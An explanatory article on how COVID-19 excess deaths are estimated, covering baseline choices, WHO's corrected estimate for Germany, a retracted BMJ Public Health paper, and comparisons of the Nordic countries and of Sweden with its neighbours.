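Mortality data cannot show intent directly, so the estimated share of governments that deliberately misreported depends on how well the economists allowed for missing tests and indirect deaths. According to Gizmodo, they found underreporting in 62 of the 134 countries, or 46 per cent. King's College London announced in *Data manipulation concealed true human cost of pandemic, study finds* (2026) that "more than half of governments worldwide" may have manipulated their data, which fits only the upper end of the range.

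The World Health Organization (WHO) found a larger gap over a longer period. Its *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. For each reported death, there was almost one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine by 2023, largely because countries were testing much less. A country's reported deaths in 2020 are therefore not comparable with its reported deaths in 2023 either.

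The global estimate of excess deaths relies heavily on modelling. When WHO first estimated excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, 84 of 194 countries had supplied no usable data for those years, according to Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In Europe, figures were available from 52 of 53 countries, and in Western Europe excess deaths were usually close to the reported number. Elsewhere the choice of measure matters more. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess COVID-19 Mortality Measures*, sorted countries into four groups from best to worst, and three fifths of the countries changed groups when ranked by excess deaths instead of official deaths.

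### How the baseline changes the total

The formula is simple:

excess deaths = deaths from all causes − expected deaths

Expected deaths are the deaths that would have occurred without the pandemic, so researchers have to estimate them from earlier years. Many use the average for 2015 to 2019. Others fit a trend to those years and extend it, as Our World in Data's *Excess mortality* (2026) does with a straight line.

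Suppose a country's population is ageing, and its deaths rise by 1,000 a year, from 100,000 in 2015 to 104,000 in 2019. The five-year average is 102,000. If the trend continues, the expected deaths are 105,000 for 2020, 106,000 for 2021 and 107,000 for 2022. If 108,000 people die in each of those three years, the country has 18,000 excess deaths measured against the average and 6,000 measured against the trend.

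Denmark shows the same effect on a smaller scale. *The aftermath of COVID-19* (Burström, Hemström and colleagues, 2024) compared Denmark's 171,232 deaths from 2020 to 2022 with two baselines. Against the 2015–2019 average, Denmark had 10,534 excess deaths, or 6.6 per cent. Against population projections made before the pandemic, which allow for ageing and falling death rates, it had 6,983, or 4.3 per cent. Sweden's figure hardly changed, at 4.4 per cent against the first baseline and 4.2 against the second. Denmark therefore did clearly worse than Sweden on the first baseline but about as well on the second.

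The five-year average has the opposite bias when researchers adjust death rates for age. The adjustment removes the effect of ageing, and what remains in most European countries is a long decline in mortality, so an average of past years is too high a baseline. If rates fall by 1.5 per cent a year, the 2015–2019 average is about 6 per cent above the expected rate for 2021. Using age-adjusted rates and this average, the ONS found that mortality from January 2020 to 1 July 2022 was 4.0 per cent below average in Sweden and 4.1 per cent below in Norway. Without the pandemic, mortality in both countries would probably have been lower still.

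#### WHO's correction for Germany

In May 2022, WHO estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about 117 per 100,000 people a year. Britain's rate was 109, lower than Germany's, Italy's and Spain's. The Week's *Does the WHO’s excess deaths data vindicate the UK pandemic response?* discussed what this meant for the British government's reputation.

The German figure was wrong. Knutson and colleagues, who had developed the method for WHO, traced the error to an adjustment for incomplete death registration. WHO had scaled up Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018, which made mortality appear to fall in 2019. The model fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, that continued this apparent fall into the pandemic, making expected deaths too low and excess deaths too high.

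Knutson and colleagues estimated 122,000 excess deaths in Germany, or about 73 per 100,000 a year, using the original death counts and a straight-line trend for expected deaths. The University of Washington reported that the correction reduced the German estimate by 37 per cent and put the country below Britain and Spain. WHO had also adjusted Sweden's counts unnecessarily, and its estimate for Sweden rose from 11,300 to 13,400 after correction.

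Before the correction, Germany's excess death rate appeared to be more than twice Sweden's. Afterwards, Germany's rate was 73 and Sweden's was about 64, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The published range for the first German estimate, 161,000 to 229,000 excess deaths, does not include the corrected figure. Such ranges account for random variation within a model, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

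The corrected figures are not final either. For the same two years, the projections used by Burström and colleagues imply about 8,600 excess deaths in Sweden, a third fewer than WHO's 13,400. One likely reason is that Sweden had unusually few deaths in 2019. When a trend line is fitted to only a few years and the last is unusually low, it slopes downwards too steeply, which makes expected deaths too low and excess deaths too high.

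#### A retracted paper on Western countries

Excess deaths also became evidence in the argument about vaccines. In June 2024, a widely reported paper in *BMJ Public Health* counted about 3.1 million excess deaths in 47 Western countries from 2020 to 2022 (summarised by Scimex, 2024). Of these, 808,000 occurred in 2022, when most countries had lifted their restrictions and vaccination was continuing. According to CIDRAP's *Excess death rates due to pandemic persisted in Western countries* (2024), critics objected that the paper implied that vaccines had caused deaths, although it had examined only how mortality changed over time.

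BMJ Group retracted the paper on 11 August 2026, saying that the paper's discussion of possible causes included misinformation and lacked balance, and that the authors had done little original work. The institution of three of the four authors had investigated and found no fabricated or falsified data. The retraction therefore gives no reason to doubt the totals, which came from Our World in Data, but the paper can no longer support any claim about what caused the deaths.

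### Six countries at three dates

The table shows COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants as the authorities recorded them at the time. The figures are rounded. The last column compares all deaths in 2020 with the 2015–2019 average. The Nordic figures in the last two columns come from Burström and colleagues. In the "by 2023" column, the Nordic figures run to the end of 2023 and the German and Italian figures to the middle of that year.

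| Country | COVID-19 deaths by mid-2020 | By end of 2020 | By 2023 | All deaths in 2020 against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 58 | 120 | 320 | +16% |
| Sweden | 52 | 84 | 257 | +8% |
| Germany | 11 | 40 | 210 | +6% |
| Denmark | 10 | 22 | 162 | +2% |
| Finland | 6 | 10 | 206 | +3% |
| Norway | 5 | 8 | 106 | 0% |

The ranking by recorded deaths hardly changed in three years, with only Denmark and Finland swapping places, but the differences between countries shrank a great deal. Italy's death rate was about five times Germany's in mid-2020 and one and a half times Germany's in 2023. Over the same period, Sweden's went from about eleven times Norway's to less than two and a half times.

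Recorded deaths became harder to compare over the same period. By the end of 2023, Denmark had recorded 59 infections per 100 inhabitants, while the other three Nordic countries had recorded between 26 and 28. When a country tests that widely, more people who die of something else will have tested positive in the previous month, and Denmark counts them as COVID-19 deaths.

Excess deaths up to the end of 2021 suggest a similar narrowing. Italy's rate was still higher than Britain's, and Britain's was well above those of Germany and Sweden, which were now close together. Germany did slightly worse than Sweden per head, but its population is somewhat older, so it has more deaths per head in any year. As a share of expected deaths, Germany did slightly better, at about 6.5 per cent compared with 7.6 per cent for Sweden in WHO's corrected estimates. Neither difference is large enough to support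 a conclusion about policy.

The largest reversal was in eastern Europe. Bulgaria, Poland and Romania, which had largely escaped the first wave, had the highest excess mortality of the 33 countries and nations in the ONS comparison, which ran to July 2022. Bulgaria's was the highest, at 18.2 per cent.

### The Nordic countries from 2020 to 2022

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden have good death registers and similar health systems, so their death totals should be among the most reliable to compare. In *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Forthun, Madsen and colleagues (2024) estimated expected deaths for each week from 2020 to 2022. They averaged three models, which they fitted to data from 2010 to 2019 because a longer period reduces the influence of any unusual year. They also weighted each country's death rates to match Denmark's 2020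 population, so that differences in age and sex would not affect the comparison.

Their results, in excess deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, were:

| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Three years together | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 | −17 to 190 |
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 | −6 to 240 |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 | 0 to 242 |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 | 59 to 321 |

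A ranking at the end of 2020 would have put Sweden last by a wide margin. Two years later it was second, almost level with Norway. Nearly two thirds of Sweden's excess deaths came in 2020, whereas Norway and Finland had most of theirs in 2022.

The ranges are so wide that the order of the first three countries could easily be different. The order also changes with the method, and each of those three had the lowest excess mortality in at least one comparison. Denmark has the lowest total in the table, Sweden has the lowest percentage in both of Burström and colleagues' calculations, and Norway was narrowly the lowest in the ONS comparison to July 2022. Finland clearly had the highest total in both studies that covered the full three years.

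Forthun and colleagues found lower excess mortality in all four countries when they used only 2015 to 2019 as the baseline. Such choices have much less effect on the difference between 2020 and the later years. In every version of the analysis, Sweden had many more excess deaths than its neighbours in the first year and fewer in the third.

### Two readings of Sweden's total

Some people take Sweden's low total as evidence that its neighbours' stricter measures only postponed deaths. Norway, Denmark and Finland kept infections low in 2020, but the virus eventually reached most people, and after three years Norway had lost about as many people per head as Sweden.

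Others argue that Sweden could have avoided some of its deaths in 2020, and that its neighbours' later losses had different causes. They can point to recorded COVID-19 deaths, which were still highest in Sweden at the end of 2023. They can also argue that many of the Swedes who died in 2020 were frail and would otherwise have died within a year or two. This effect, which demographers call mortality displacement, would make Sweden's later figures look better than its situation was.

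Death rates among people aged 85 to 89 fit parts of both accounts. In 2019, Sweden and Norway both had 100.7 deaths per 1,000 people in this age group.

| Year | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100.7 | 100.7 |
| 2020 | 111.8 | 99.9 |
| 2021 | 100.7 | 103.4 |
| 2022 | 100.8 | 109.3 |

Norway's rate in 2022 was 8.6 above its 2019 level, about three quarters of Sweden's rise of 11.1 in 2020. This delayed rise fits the first reading. But Sweden's rate fell back to its 2019 level and no lower. If many very frail people had died early, the rate would probably have dipped noticeably in 2021, although this is a weak test because deaths in 2019 were unusually low. Displacement may also have been small elsewhere. A University of Hong Kong analysis of 34 countries found that it was uncommon and accounted for only a small share of pandemic deaths, according to Bloomberg Law's *Covid Left Lasting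 Rise in Deaths in Rich Countries, Study Shows* (2026).

Norway and Denmark may have had the opposite kind of displacement, with some deaths delayed. Forthun and colleagues note that fewer people than expected died there in the winter of 2020–21, when distancing also suppressed other infections. Some frail people who survived that winter probably died in the following two years, which would have raised the later totals.

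Some writers explain Sweden's first wave in a similar way, arguing that because so few people had died in 2019, an unusually large number of frail people were still alive when the virus arrived. In a study that Burström and colleagues cite, researchers tested this idea against Danish data. They found that the effect could explain only a small part of Sweden's excess deaths among old people, and they considered differences in policy more important.

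Even if Norway's measures had only postponed deaths, a three-year total would not show the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people in one country die in the spring of 2020, and 1,000 similar people in a second country die in the spring of 2022. Both countries have the same number of deaths, but the people in the second had 2,000 more years of life between them. Over a long enough period, death totals would not reflect any postponement, because everyone dies eventually. People may reasonably disagree about whether the added years were worth the costs of restrictions, and mortality data cannot settle that question.

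#### What happened between spring 2020 and the final total

Vaccines made postponed infections less deadly. For example, if 1 per cent of infected people die before vaccination and 0.1 per cent die after it, a country that delays a million infections until people are vaccinated has 1,000 deaths instead of 10,000. If a vaccine had taken five years, the same measures would have saved fewer lives, because few countries could have kept them up that long. The final total therefore depends partly on when vaccines arrived, and governments choosing their measures in spring 2020 could not have known whether one would arrive within a year or at all.

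All four Nordic countries eventually vaccinated most of their people, but Finland and Norway were slower to give second doses. Forthun and colleagues suggest this could explain some of the difference in when deaths peaked.

Mortality in Denmark, Finland and Norway began to rise in the second half of 2021, as Delta and then Omicron spread. Both were more contagious than earlier variants, and Delta also caused more severe illness. By November 2021, about twice as many people had been infected in Sweden as in its neighbours, so more Swedes had some immunity from infection. All four countries lifted their restrictions around the beginning of February 2022, and a large share of people in Denmark, Finland and Norway then caught the virus. Of the factors that affected excess deaths that year, only the low number of earlier infections resulted directly from what governments did in 2020. The others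 were the decision to reopen in 2022, the variant, the vaccines and delayed medical care.

Policies in the four countries also became more alike. Burström and colleagues cite a study based on the Oxford database that found a lower response score for Sweden in March and April 2020, but similar average scores for Sweden, Finland and Norway over March to June. In November 2020, Sweden limited public gatherings to eight people, and in January 2021 a new law let its government close shops and restaurants. Sweden's excess deaths in 2020 came in one peak in April and May and another in November and December, so even the 2020 total combines deaths under two different policies.

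A fair test of the spring decision would have to estimate how many Swedes would have died by the end of 2022 if their government had locked down in March 2020 and then acted as it did later. The synthetic Sweden described earlier stops in September 2020, before the second wave. It suggests that a lockdown would have reduced deaths in the first wave, and the equal totals of Sweden and Norway do not contradict this. If a lockdown had prevented 40 deaths per 100,000 in spring 2020, and unrelated problems in 2022 had caused 40 extra deaths per 100,000 in Norway, the two countries would still have had equal totals.
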